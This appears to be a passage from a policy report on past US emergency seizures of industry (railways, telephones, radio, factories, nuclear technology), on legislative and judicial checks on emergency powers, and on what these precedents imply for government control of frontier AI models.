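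## What happened to industries seized in past emergencies?

The US government gave back nearly all the businesses it took over in the two world wars, most of them within about two years. Nuclear technology is the main exception. The government paid for most of that industry, allowed no private ownership of reactors until 1954, and still controls parts of it.

### Railways

By the end of 1917, war freight had jammed the Atlantic ports, and the railways couldn't get their empty wagons back. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways on 28 December, using a 1916 army funding law that let the president control transport in wartime. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran them as one system, and the company presidents stayed on as his agents. Burns argues in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government rented the railways rather than nationalised them.

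Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the government could pay each railroad company annual rent of up to its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept any surplus and covered any shortfall. Rates rose by 28 per cent, but wages also increased, leaving a large shortfall, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013).

The Act allowed federal control for up to 21 months after the president proclaimed that a peace treaty had been ratified. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not make peace with Germany until 1921, so the 21 months had not begun when Wilson returned the railways on 1 March 1920. McAdoo and his successor had both asked Congress for five more years of federal control, and the unions wanted permanent public ownership, but the businesses that paid the higher freight rates wanted the railways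 returned to private control.

In 1920, Congress changed the prewar railroad system by giving federal regulators new powers to set minimum rates and approve mergers. The National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration* show that the wartime agency kept settling accounts for years and closed only in 1939.

### Telephones and telegraphs

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had wanted the government to own the telephone system since 1913. He got his chance in 1918, when telegraph workers threatened to strike. Congress passed a joint resolution that let the president take over the telephone and telegraph systems, after Wilson gave assurances that he would do so only if there was a strike. The union had already called off its strike, but Wilson used the power six days after signing the resolution.

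The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network. Burleson told all the companies' employees to keep working under the same managers, and from January 1919 a board of industry executives ran the system. The government guaranteed the usual dividend of AT&T, the largest company. Burleson also encouraged competing companies to merge, raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent and introduced a connection charge that AT&T had long wanted. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) estimates that the higher charges increased AT&T's local revenue by about 14 per cent, and notes that the company would have struggled to win such increases state by state.

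Almost everyone else disliked the arrangement. Customers paid more, state regulators lost control of local rates, and workers found that Burleson considered any strike against the government illegitimate. The congressman who had sponsored the takeover said he owed the public an apology. The government returned the system on 31 July 1919, almost nine months after the fighting ended, and paid AT&T about $9 million to cover its losses. The connection charge stayed, and the mergers helped AT&T regain its dominance.

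Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run networks best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment. Frontier AI meets neither condition. However, the telephone takeover wasn't a fair test of public management, because the war had raised labour and copper prices, which private managers would also have had to pay.

### Radio

President Wilson took control of radio as soon as the United States entered World War I in April 1917, under a 1912 law that allowed it in wartime. The Navy took over more than fifty commercial stations, closed the rest and made amateurs seal their equipment. It also protected manufacturers from patent claims, which let them combine inventions that rival companies had kept from one another.

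Ten days after the armistice, the Navy's allies in Congress introduced a bill to make the Navy's control of radio permanent. The bill failed, partly because the Navy had angered Congress by buying up radio companies. But the Navy did not want to return the industry to its largest firm, American Marconi, which it believed was under British control. It asked General Electric to set up a new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business. RCA's charter allowed only US citizens as directors and limited foreign shareholders to 20 per cent.

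The remaining stations went back to private control on 1 March 1920. Congress later wrote a similar limit on foreign ownership into radio licensing law, where it remains.

### Factories and a mail-order company

During the Second World War, the US government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). It usually did so to end a strike or enforce a ruling by the War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes. An official took formal control, and the managers normally kept running the plant.

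Most of these seizures were short. Of the first 28 World War II seizures in a list published with the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel decision, half lasted about two months or less. Eight lasted eleven months or longer, including one small railway that stayed under government control for three and a half years. Owners could claim compensation for losses that the seizure caused, but the amounts could be small. One coal company won $2,241 for the higher wages that the government had made it pay.

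The most controversial seizure involved Montgomery Ward, a huge mail-order retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions. In April 1944 he defied the War Labor Board and his Chicago workers went on strike. President Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over. When Avery refused to leave his office, the attorney general had soldiers carry him out, and newspapers across the country ran a photograph of it on their front pages.

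The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize plants equipped to produce articles useful to the war. Montgomery Ward's lawyers argued that a shop was not such a plant. But to get scarce supplies, the company had earlier told the government that it was essential, and the attorney general used this against it. An AI company that seeks faster permits by calling itself vital to national security could give government lawyers the same argument.

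A Gallup poll found that about 60 per cent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, and the government left after two weeks. It had gained little, since Avery could still manage much of the company by telephone. After another strike that December, the government seized Montgomery Ward's operations in nine cities and kept them until October 1945. A district court ruled against the second seizure, but an appeals court reversed that ruling. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because the government had already returned the property, so the case set no binding precedent.

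### The Manhattan Project

Physicists rather than officials began nuclear secrecy in 1940, when Leo Szilard and others in the United States started withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that one of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

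The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme, later known as the Manhattan Project, in 1942. The Army relied on the president's war powers and a 1941 law that relaxed the rules on military contracts. Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

Most Manhattan Project workers were employed by contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. The Army seized land for its sites and paid the owners, but it mostly had new plants built instead of seizing existing ones.

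The government had no nuclear industry to give back in 1945, because it owned the plants and the material and no civilian customers were asking for either.

### A monopoly without an expiry date

Congress made the government's wartime control of nuclear technology permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Much of the debate was about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. Congress chose civilians, and a five-member Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

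The Act made the commission the owner of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and the government revoked existing patents of this kind and compensated their owners.

The Act automatically made secret all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist working alone could have an idea that was secret before any official knew about it.

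These powers didn't depend on a declared emergency and had no expiration date, so supporters of the monopoly never had to win a vote to renew it. Burleson and the Navy, by contrast, had needed new laws to keep control of the telephones and radio.

The monopoly still did not stop other countries from building atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The 1946 Act cut off Britain, which had worked on the project, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

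By 1954 the government wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations, which they could hardly do without owning reactors or seeing the research. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let companies own reactors under licence and gave them access to more of the secret information. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

### What the government still controls

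Companies still need a federal licence to operate a reactor or possess fissile material, and they need permission to share many kinds of nuclear technology abroad. They cannot own nuclear weapons, although contractors continue to run the laboratories that design them.

The automatic secrecy rule is also still in force, and it can apply to research the government did not fund. Silex, an Australian company, privately developed a method for enriching uranium with lasers, and the Energy Department classified parts of it in 2001.

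Mark and Scher see the nuclear rules as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They point out that nine countries have nuclear weapons, but no terrorist or other non-state group has been widely reported to have one. They accept that secrecy may have contributed to this indirectly. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material probably mattered more. In 1979 a magazine writer worked out a good deal about the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The government gave up trying to block the article after similar information appeared elsewhere, but readers still couldn't build a bomb without fissile material.

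| Industry | Legal basis | Who ran it day to day | Compensation | When private control returned | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1916 army funding law | Federal agency, through company managers | Based on average income before the takeover | 1 March 1920 | Wider federal control of rates and mergers |
| Telephones and telegraphs | 1918 joint resolution | Company staff, under the Post Office | AT&T's dividend guaranteed; losses covered | 31 July 1919 | Connection charge, standard long-distance rates |
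| Radio | 1912 radio law | Navy | Owners entitled to fair payment; Navy bought some companies | 1 March 1920 | RCA; limits on foreign ownership |
| Factories, 1941–45 | War powers; later also the draft law and the War Labor Disputes Act | Usually existing managers, under a federal agency | Losses the seizure caused | Often within about two months | Little; Congress let the 1943 seizure power lapse |
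| Nuclear technology | War powers, then the 1946 Act | Contractors, under the Army and then the commission | Contractors' costs; payment for land and patents | Reactors from 1954, fuel from 1964, weapons never | Licensing, automatic secrecy, weapons monopoly |

### Which case does AI most resemble?

Ordinary AI services are most like the telephone system, because businesses and the public already use them and would object if the government ran them badly or charged more. Nuclear technology had no such customers in 1946. But customers' objections would protect only products that people can buy. If the government took a model that its developer had never released, few people would know enough about it to object.

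The telephone comparison also works well for staff, because the government needed AT&T's engineers and operators, and an AI laboratory's researchers would be at least as hard to replace. But running a finished model is easier than training the next one, and could be more like running an arms factory. In 1918 the War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson and had a government corporation operate it for over four months. A government that wanted only to use an existing model might manage with a small team, at least until the model went out of date.

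None of these cases involved an asset that could be copied and used as easily as an AI model. The government couldn't return a railway and keep it, but it could return a developer's data centres and keep a copy of the model weights. Nuclear weapon designs can be copied too, but they are useless without fissile material. AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material is computing power, which is much easier to buy than plutonium. A government would therefore find it harder to keep a monopoly on AI than on nuclear weapons once the weights had leaked.

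The nuclear comparison is strongest on secrecy, though only for some AI work. Officials already keep their cyber tests secret, and developers guard their training methods. But Chinese companies publish the weights of capable models, and researchers around the world publish their methods. Automatic secrecy in the United States would not withdraw any of this material, and it would stop American researchers from discussing work that their foreign rivals could read.

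After a crisis, a government might well return the public AI services but keep secret models for defence. It might also follow the example of radio and leave AI in private hands, but only with companies whose owners it trusted.

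## Can legislatures and expiry dates end an emergency?

Federal control of the American railways and telephones ended partly because it rested on temporary laws that Congress chose not to extend. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 also makes emergencies formally temporary, but a president can renew one indefinitely, and Congress can rarely stop it.

### Renewal and review

A national emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before that date, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The president can also end an emergency at any time, and Congress can end one by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

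The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) is little more than a page long. It renews the emergency that President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis, because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981, the month Iran released the hostages. The emergency is now 47 years old and will last until at least November 2027 unless someone ends it sooner.

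Presidents occasionally miss a renewal deadline, with little effect. The Brennan Center notes that a separate Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come too early. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but President Obama had already declared a new one that protected the same property.

Congress was supposed to check the use of emergency powers. The Act says that each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency within six months of its declaration, and every six months after that. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found a public record of only two such reviews before 2005. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held both in 1980 under its chairman, Frank Church, who had led the investigation behind the Act. Both times, the committee decided that the Iran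 emergency should continue. Congress now treats the review as an opportunity to vote, and an emergency can continue without a vote.

### What *Chadha* changed

Under the original Act, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass by simple majority and the president cannot veto. Many other laws of the time contained a similar "legislative veto". The Supreme Court ruled against these vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution overruling the judge. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by sending a measure through both houses and then to the president.

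In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act with a joint resolution. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, thought it would make little practical difference, because Congress and the president would reach the same impasse either way.

If every member votes, Congress needs 218 representatives and 51 senators to pass a resolution ending an emergency, and 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto. If the president vetoes the resolution, 34 senators can therefore keep the emergency going even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it.

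A resolution without the force of law can do little. In June 2026, both houses of Congress passed one directing Trump to withdraw US forces from hostilities against Iran, the Senate by 50 votes to 48. The White House responded that it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

### The border and the tariffs

Congress first tried to end an emergency by joint resolution against a president's wishes in 2019, after Trump declared one to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59–41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Under the 1976 rules, that would have ended the emergency within a month of its declaration. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's override vote got 248 of the 286 votes it needed. Both houses passed another resolution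 that September, but Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him. President Biden ended the emergency when he took office in January 2021.

The tariff emergencies of 2025 exposed another weakness, which is that the House can vote to suspend the Act's deadline for committees. The Act gives a committee fifteen calendar days to consider a resolution, after which any member of the House can try to force it to the floor. In March 2025, House Republican leaders used the rule for debating a government funding bill to stop the count of days for three of the tariff emergencies until the end of the session, as Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains. Senator Kaine's office complained in a letter that the House had voted four times for rules that treated March to the following January as a single day. Democrats had done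 much the same in 2021, when they switched off the Act's procedure for the pandemic emergency.

The Senate passed a resolution against the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs by 51–48 in April 2025. In October it voted 52–48 to end the Brazil emergency, 50–46 on Canada again, and 51–47 on the emergency behind Trump's global tariffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Snubs Trump on Trade in Third Anti-Tariff Vote This Week* (2025) and news reports on the other two votes. House leaders refused to take up any of the four resolutions.

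On 10 February 2026, House leaders tried to extend the block on tariff votes until 31 July, but lost 214–217 because three Republicans joined the Democrats (Roll Call, *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs*, 2026). The next day the House voted 219–211 to end the Canada emergency. Overriding a veto with the same turnout would have taken 287 votes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* calls the vote a symbolic victory and notes that many Republicans who privately disliked the tariffs still voted with Trump. They had little reason to anger him over a resolution he would veto, especially when the Supreme Court might end the tariffs anyway.

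The Court ruled against the tariffs on 20 February, but the ruling did not end the emergencies themselves. Trump had declared the global trade emergency to impose tariffs, and he renewed it in March even though he could no longer use it for that purpose.

Some emergencies last because Congress is content with them. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five old sanctions emergencies, over Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and none got more than 30 votes. By February 2025 only one termination resolution had become law. It ended the pandemic emergency in April 2023, and Biden, who signed it, had already planned to end that emergency a month later. Congress has therefore never used the Act to end an emergency that a president was determined to keep.

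### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution gives its legislature the power that the US Congress lost. The president can declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it, and cannot veto that demand.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralysing the government with budget cuts and impeachments. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's party, soon called the declaration wrong and promised to stop it.

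A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Police were already blocking the Assembly's gates. They let members through for about half an hour and then shut them out again. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, climbed over the perimeter fence. Lee streamed his journey live and asked the public to come. Thousands of people gathered outside, and some stood in front of military vehicles.

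Helicopters carrying special forces began landing on the grounds shortly before midnight. At about 12:30 a.m. soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. Staff had piled furniture against the doors, and they sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Woo opened the session just before 12:50. Members shouted at him to hurry, but he waited until the motion was properly before the chamber, so that nobody could later dispute the vote.

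At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The soldiers started to leave soon afterwards. Yoon did not respond until about 4:30 a.m., when he announced that he would comply. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

The voting rule was essential, because an American president could have vetoed the resolution and taken ten days to do it. Opposition members also held a majority in the Assembly, and most of those members were close enough to reach the building that night. Yoon had left the phone network and internet running, so they could find out where to go.

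But the rule would have been useless if members had been unable to meet. They needed 151 votes, so keeping forty of the 190 outside would have defeated the resolution. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag members out, which the troops never did. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Many Koreans remembered May 1980, when the army closed the Assembly before it could debate ending an earlier period of martial law.

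### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

Under a sunset clause, a power ends if the legislature does nothing. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, is a good test of how well this works. It expanded the government's surveillance powers, and sixteen of its provisions were due to expire on 31 December 2005.

As the date approached, a group of senators from both parties blocked renewal because they wanted more protection for civil liberties. Congress passed two short extensions and then a compromise, which President George W. Bush signed in March 2006. The compromise made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent.

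The other two powers got a new expiry date. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The second, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" with an order from a secret court. A 2004 power to monitor a "lone wolf", a foreign suspect with no known link to a terrorist group, was set to expire on the same date. Congress extended all three several times, usually with little debate, and in 2011 it renewed them until 1 June 2015.

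In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Before the three powers were next due to expire, the House passed a bill to end the bulk collection, Senate leaders wanted to renew the powers unchanged, and Senator Rand Paul refused to allow a short extension. The powers lapsed at midnight on 31 May 2015. Two days later, Congress restored them in the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection.

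The powers lapsed again on 15 March 2020. Both houses passed bills to renew them, but the versions differed. Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and the House called off its final vote. By 2025 Congress had still not revived the powers, although the FBI could keep using them for investigations begun before the lapse.

Critics of sunset clauses can point to the fourteen provisions that became permanent in less than five years. An expiry date can also make a bad law easier to pass. Legislators who would otherwise reject a sweeping power may accept it in a panic if they think they can reconsider it later. By then, ending the power may be politically riskier than renewing it, as with Hungary's migration emergency. Congress often renews such powers inside larger bills that it can hardly reject, as it did with the surveillance powers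 in a 2019 funding law and, more recently, with the Defense Production Act.

The law professor Jacob Gersen argued the opposite in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). An executive that needs a power renewed has to bargain for it, and the legislature can demand information in return. The 2006 renewal supports this, because it required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. The audit found that the FBI had broken the rules and underreported the letters to Congress.

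Members of Congress voted to extend section 215 in 2010 and 2011, while most of the public did not know how it was being used. The administration had prepared a classified explanation for members, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. The sunset forced a real debate only after a leak. Still, the leak might have achieved less without the sunset, because opponents of bulk collection would have had to get a new law past reluctant Senate leaders. As the deadline approached, those leaders had to make concessions or lose the powers altogether.

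### Making inaction end the emergency

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a much stricter sunset in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for about a week, or until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version that stops at 60 per cent. Ackerman would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency.

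The rising majorities are meant to check governments that control their own legislatures. In Hungary, Orbán's two-thirds majority could have won the first two votes alone, but not the third. However, it could also have amended the constitution to remove the rule. Another objection is that if a real emergency lasted for years, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency powers or demand favours for their votes. Ackerman answers that a legislature facing a long danger can pass ordinary laws to deal with it.

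The main reform proposal in Congress is the ARTICLE ONE Act. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* explains that an emergency would end after 30 days unless a majority of both houses approved it. Any member could force a vote, and senators could not filibuster. Approval would last up to a year, after which Congress would have to vote again, according to JURIST's *The Art of Nonviolent Reform* (2025). Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, says an earlier version would invert the present system. A president can now keep an emergency in place with the support of 34 senators, but would need a majority in both houses under the bill.

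The idea has had support from both parties for years but hasn't become law. A Senate committee approved a version by 12 votes to 2 in July 2019, and a House committee approved one in September 2024. Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced it on 20 August 2026, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), from Cohen's office. They will have to start again if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Another bill, the House of Representatives' *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025), also has a 30-day limit.

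Earlier versions of the ARTICLE ONE Act left the existing rules in place for emergencies that used only IEEPA's sanctions powers. This exemption made the bill easier to support, since few members want to vote on dozens of sanctions programmes every year, but it would have covered most of the emergencies now in force.

Congress already accepts automatic expiry in trade law. Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress’s Problem* (2026) reported that after losing in the Supreme Court, Trump turned to a 1974 law under which tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

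Several states changed their rules after the pandemic. Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that Wolf could veto the resolution, much as in *Chadha*. In May 2021 voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that reversed that result. A disaster declaration now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority of both chambers can end it sooner without the governor's consent. The governor cannot declare a new emergency based on substantially the same facts unless the legislature agrees.

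Pennsylvania's legislature used the new power within weeks to end the pandemic emergency. That August it let Wolf's emergency over opioid addiction expire after more than three years. The limit has not stopped governors from responding to sudden disasters. When part of Interstate 95 collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro declared an emergency and reopened the road in twelve days.

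In 2021, legislators in Kentucky and Ohio also overrode their governors' vetoes to give the legislature more control over emergencies. Public health officials objected that legislators might end an emergency for political reasons during an outbreak. The worry is reasonable, especially in states where the legislature meets for only a few months a year.

| Rule | How long the executive can act alone | What extends the emergency | How the legislature can end it |
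|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 version | No limit | President's yearly notice | Majority of both houses |
| National Emergencies Act since 1985 | No limit | President's yearly notice | Majority of both houses if the president signs; otherwise two-thirds of both |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days | Majority of both houses, for up to a year | Either house can withhold approval |
| Ackerman's proposal | About a week | Majority, then 60, 70 and 80 per cent, every two months | A large enough minority can refuse an extension |
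| Pennsylvania since 2021 | 21 days | Majority of both chambers | Majority of both chambers, or by doing nothing |
| South Korea | No limit | Nothing needed | Majority of all members |

### An emergency over AI

The Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. If it had been an emergency order under the ARTICLE ONE Act or Pennsylvania's rule, it would have ended before the legislature had to vote. In that time, a government could also copy a developer's model weights or give them to the armed forces, and no later vote would reverse that. Under the National Emergencies Act, ending an emergency doesn't affect "any action taken" before the end date.

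A shorter limit would help with this but could end a necessary order too early. Suppose thieves had stolen a dangerous model and police were still looking for copies after a week. If Congress was deadlocked over something else, restrictions on the computing power needed to run the model might lapse during the search. Legislators would also have trouble judging whether the danger had passed, because most of the evidence would come from the government that wanted the emergency power or the developer that wanted its model back.

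Secrecy is harder to deal with than speed. The president must publish an emergency declaration, but an order to a company under it can be classified, and Congress cannot sensibly vote on restrictions it doesn't know about. The history of section 215 suggests that even a regular renewal vote may reveal little. Congress.wiki's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill that would make the president share with Congress the emergency orders that the executive branch drafts in advance. Some members would then know what a president was preparing to do, but they might still not know about an order already given to an AI developer.

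All these checks also apply only to declared emergencies, and the government acted against Anthropic in 2026 without declaring one. Limiting the powers it used would have required a new law, which the president could have vetoed.

Legislatures can act quickly when they know what is happening. South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after President Yoon declared it, but he had done so on live television. If he had secretly ordered a company to hand over its best AI model, the members probably wouldn't have known about it that night.

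## Do courts restrain emergency powers?

A court can block an emergency order without a majority in the legislature, but somebody affected by the order has to sue first. The judges may then have to decide whether an emergency exists, whether a statute gives the government the power it claims, or whether the order violates anyone's rights. American judges usually avoid ruling on whether an emergency exists. They are most willing to decide what a statute allows, and their record of protecting rights in wartime is mixed.

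### Is there really an emergency?

For nearly two centuries, American judges have let the president decide whether a danger justifies using emergency powers. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about a man who had refused to serve in the militia during the War of 1812, the Supreme Court held that only the president could decide whether the danger justified calling out the militia.

The National Emergencies Act also doesn't define a national emergency, so judges have no definition to test a declaration against. Canadian judges could rule against the 2022 declaration partly because Canada's Emergencies Act does define one.

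Courts have been bolder with state governors. In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared martial law in the East Texas oil fields and used troops to limit production, after overproduction had driven down the price of oil. The Supreme Court held in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) that judges could decide whether he had gone too far, and that conditions in the oil fields did not justify the limits.

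Judges reviewing a president's use of emergency powers tend to look for a way to decide the case on the statute's wording. On 4 October 2025, Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect immigration officers around Chicago. He relied on a law that applies when a president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". A federal judge blocked the deployment on 9 October. According to WTTW's *Supreme Court Upholds Block of Trump’s National Guard Deployment*, she saw "no credible evidence" of a danger of rebellion in Illinois.

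The U.S. Supreme Court left her order in place on 23 December, by six votes to three. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the military, so Trump first needed legal authority to enforce the law with soldiers, and the government had not identified any. The decision did not rest on disagreement with Trump about the danger, and the Court expressly declined to say whether judges can review a president's findings.

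The state had not defended this reading of "regular forces" on appeal. Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort* traces it to a brief by a law professor, Marty Lederman. The majority seems to have preferred a new argument about the meaning of that phrase to a ruling on how dangerous Chicago was. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, saw no basis for rejecting Trump's assessment.

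Judges can also accept the president's facts and ask whether they meet the statute's requirements. In March 2025, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". He said a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was carrying out an invasion. That September, a panel of the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against him because the government's own facts did not amount to a war, invasion or incursion (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025, *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*).

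The full Fifth Circuit withdrew that ruling and reheard the case. In *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026), it dismissed the appeal because the government had by then deported all three men under ordinary immigration law. Judge James Ho wrote separately that judges must defer when a president declares an invasion.

The federal trade court used the same method in May 2026, when it ruled on the replacement tariffs Trump had imposed under a 1974 law that requires a "balance-of-payments" deficit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that the court took Trump's stated facts as true and held, by two votes to one, that they described other kinds of deficit. The government appealed the next day.

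This method could matter if a president invoked IEEPA in response to an escaped American model, since a judge could accept everything in the declaration and still find no foreign threat in it. But the government's lawyers write the declaration and could word it to avoid that finding.

### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the most important recent ruling on an emergency statute, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6-3 that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, and Trump argued that tariffs do this. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

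The government had also argued that nobody could review the emergency declarations themselves. The Court did not need to decide that, because the tariffs would have been unlawful even in a real emergency.

Only Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which they said has no exception for emergency statutes. Justice Elena Kagan and two others agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to show this. Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the other two dissenters thought IEEPA authorised tariffs.

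An AI developer therefore can't assume that a majority would apply the doctrine to an emergency order. The developer might have more success with the doctrine against a purely domestic order than the importers did. All three dissenters have applied it in domestic cases, such as the student loan cancellation case, and Kavanaugh's dissent argued for an exception in foreign affairs.

*Learning Resources* would give the developer of a foreign model little protection, because the majority described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of IEEPA. A president cannot use the law to tax foreign AI chips, but may still be able to use it to ban them.

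Trump announced the first of these tariffs on 1 February 2025 and the worldwide ones on 2 April. The trade court ruled against them that May, and a second court did so the next day. Both decisions were put on hold during the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). So the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months after it first lost, and the earliest had been in effect for about a year when the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026. Trump announced the replacement tariffs the same day.

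### Rights in wartime

*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the best-known example of judicial deference, in which a court accepts the government's account of facts or needs without fully testing it. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, had stayed in his home town in California after the army ordered people of Japanese descent to leave. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. The majority accepted the army's claim that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

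On the same day, the Court ruled unanimously for Mitsuye Endo, who was still in a camp although the government admitted she was loyal. It held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the camps to keep loyal citizens, but it did not say that detaining her violated the Constitution. The justices were more willing to limit the programme by interpreting the law than by enforcing constitutional rights.

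In the early 1980s, researchers found that government lawyers had known that other agencies disputed the army's claims of Japanese American spying and had not told the Court. A federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1984. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided". But the same ruling upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, deferring to the government's account of the danger. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of repeating *Korematsu*'s reasoning.

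The Court was less deferential about detention after September 11. Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan in 2001, spent more than two years in military custody without charge. The government's evidence was a short statement by a Pentagon official who had no first-hand knowledge of the capture. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), most justices agreed that Congress had authorised such detentions, but eight of the nine rejected the government's claim that it could hold him on this evidence without a fair hearing. Hamdi never got the hearing, and the government sent him to Saudi Arabia that October on condition that he give up his citizenship.

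*Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) went further, because the Court ruled against both the president and Congress. Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian arrested in Bosnia, had been held at the American base in Guantánamo Bay since January 2002. Congress had barred detainees there from challenging their imprisonment in the ordinary courts, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution gave them the right to do so. A judge then examined the evidence against Boumediene, found that it came from a single unnamed source, and ordered his release. He left Guantánamo in May 2009, after more than seven years.

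### Measuring the effect of war

Famous cases are a poor guide to how judges usually behave, because people remember the extreme ones. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) tested whether the Supreme Court protects rights less in wartime, using 3,344 cases about rights and liberties from 1941 to 2001, about 23 per cent of them decided during a war. The study matched wartime cases with peacetime cases that were similar in other ways, such as how liberal the Court was and how the lower court had ruled.

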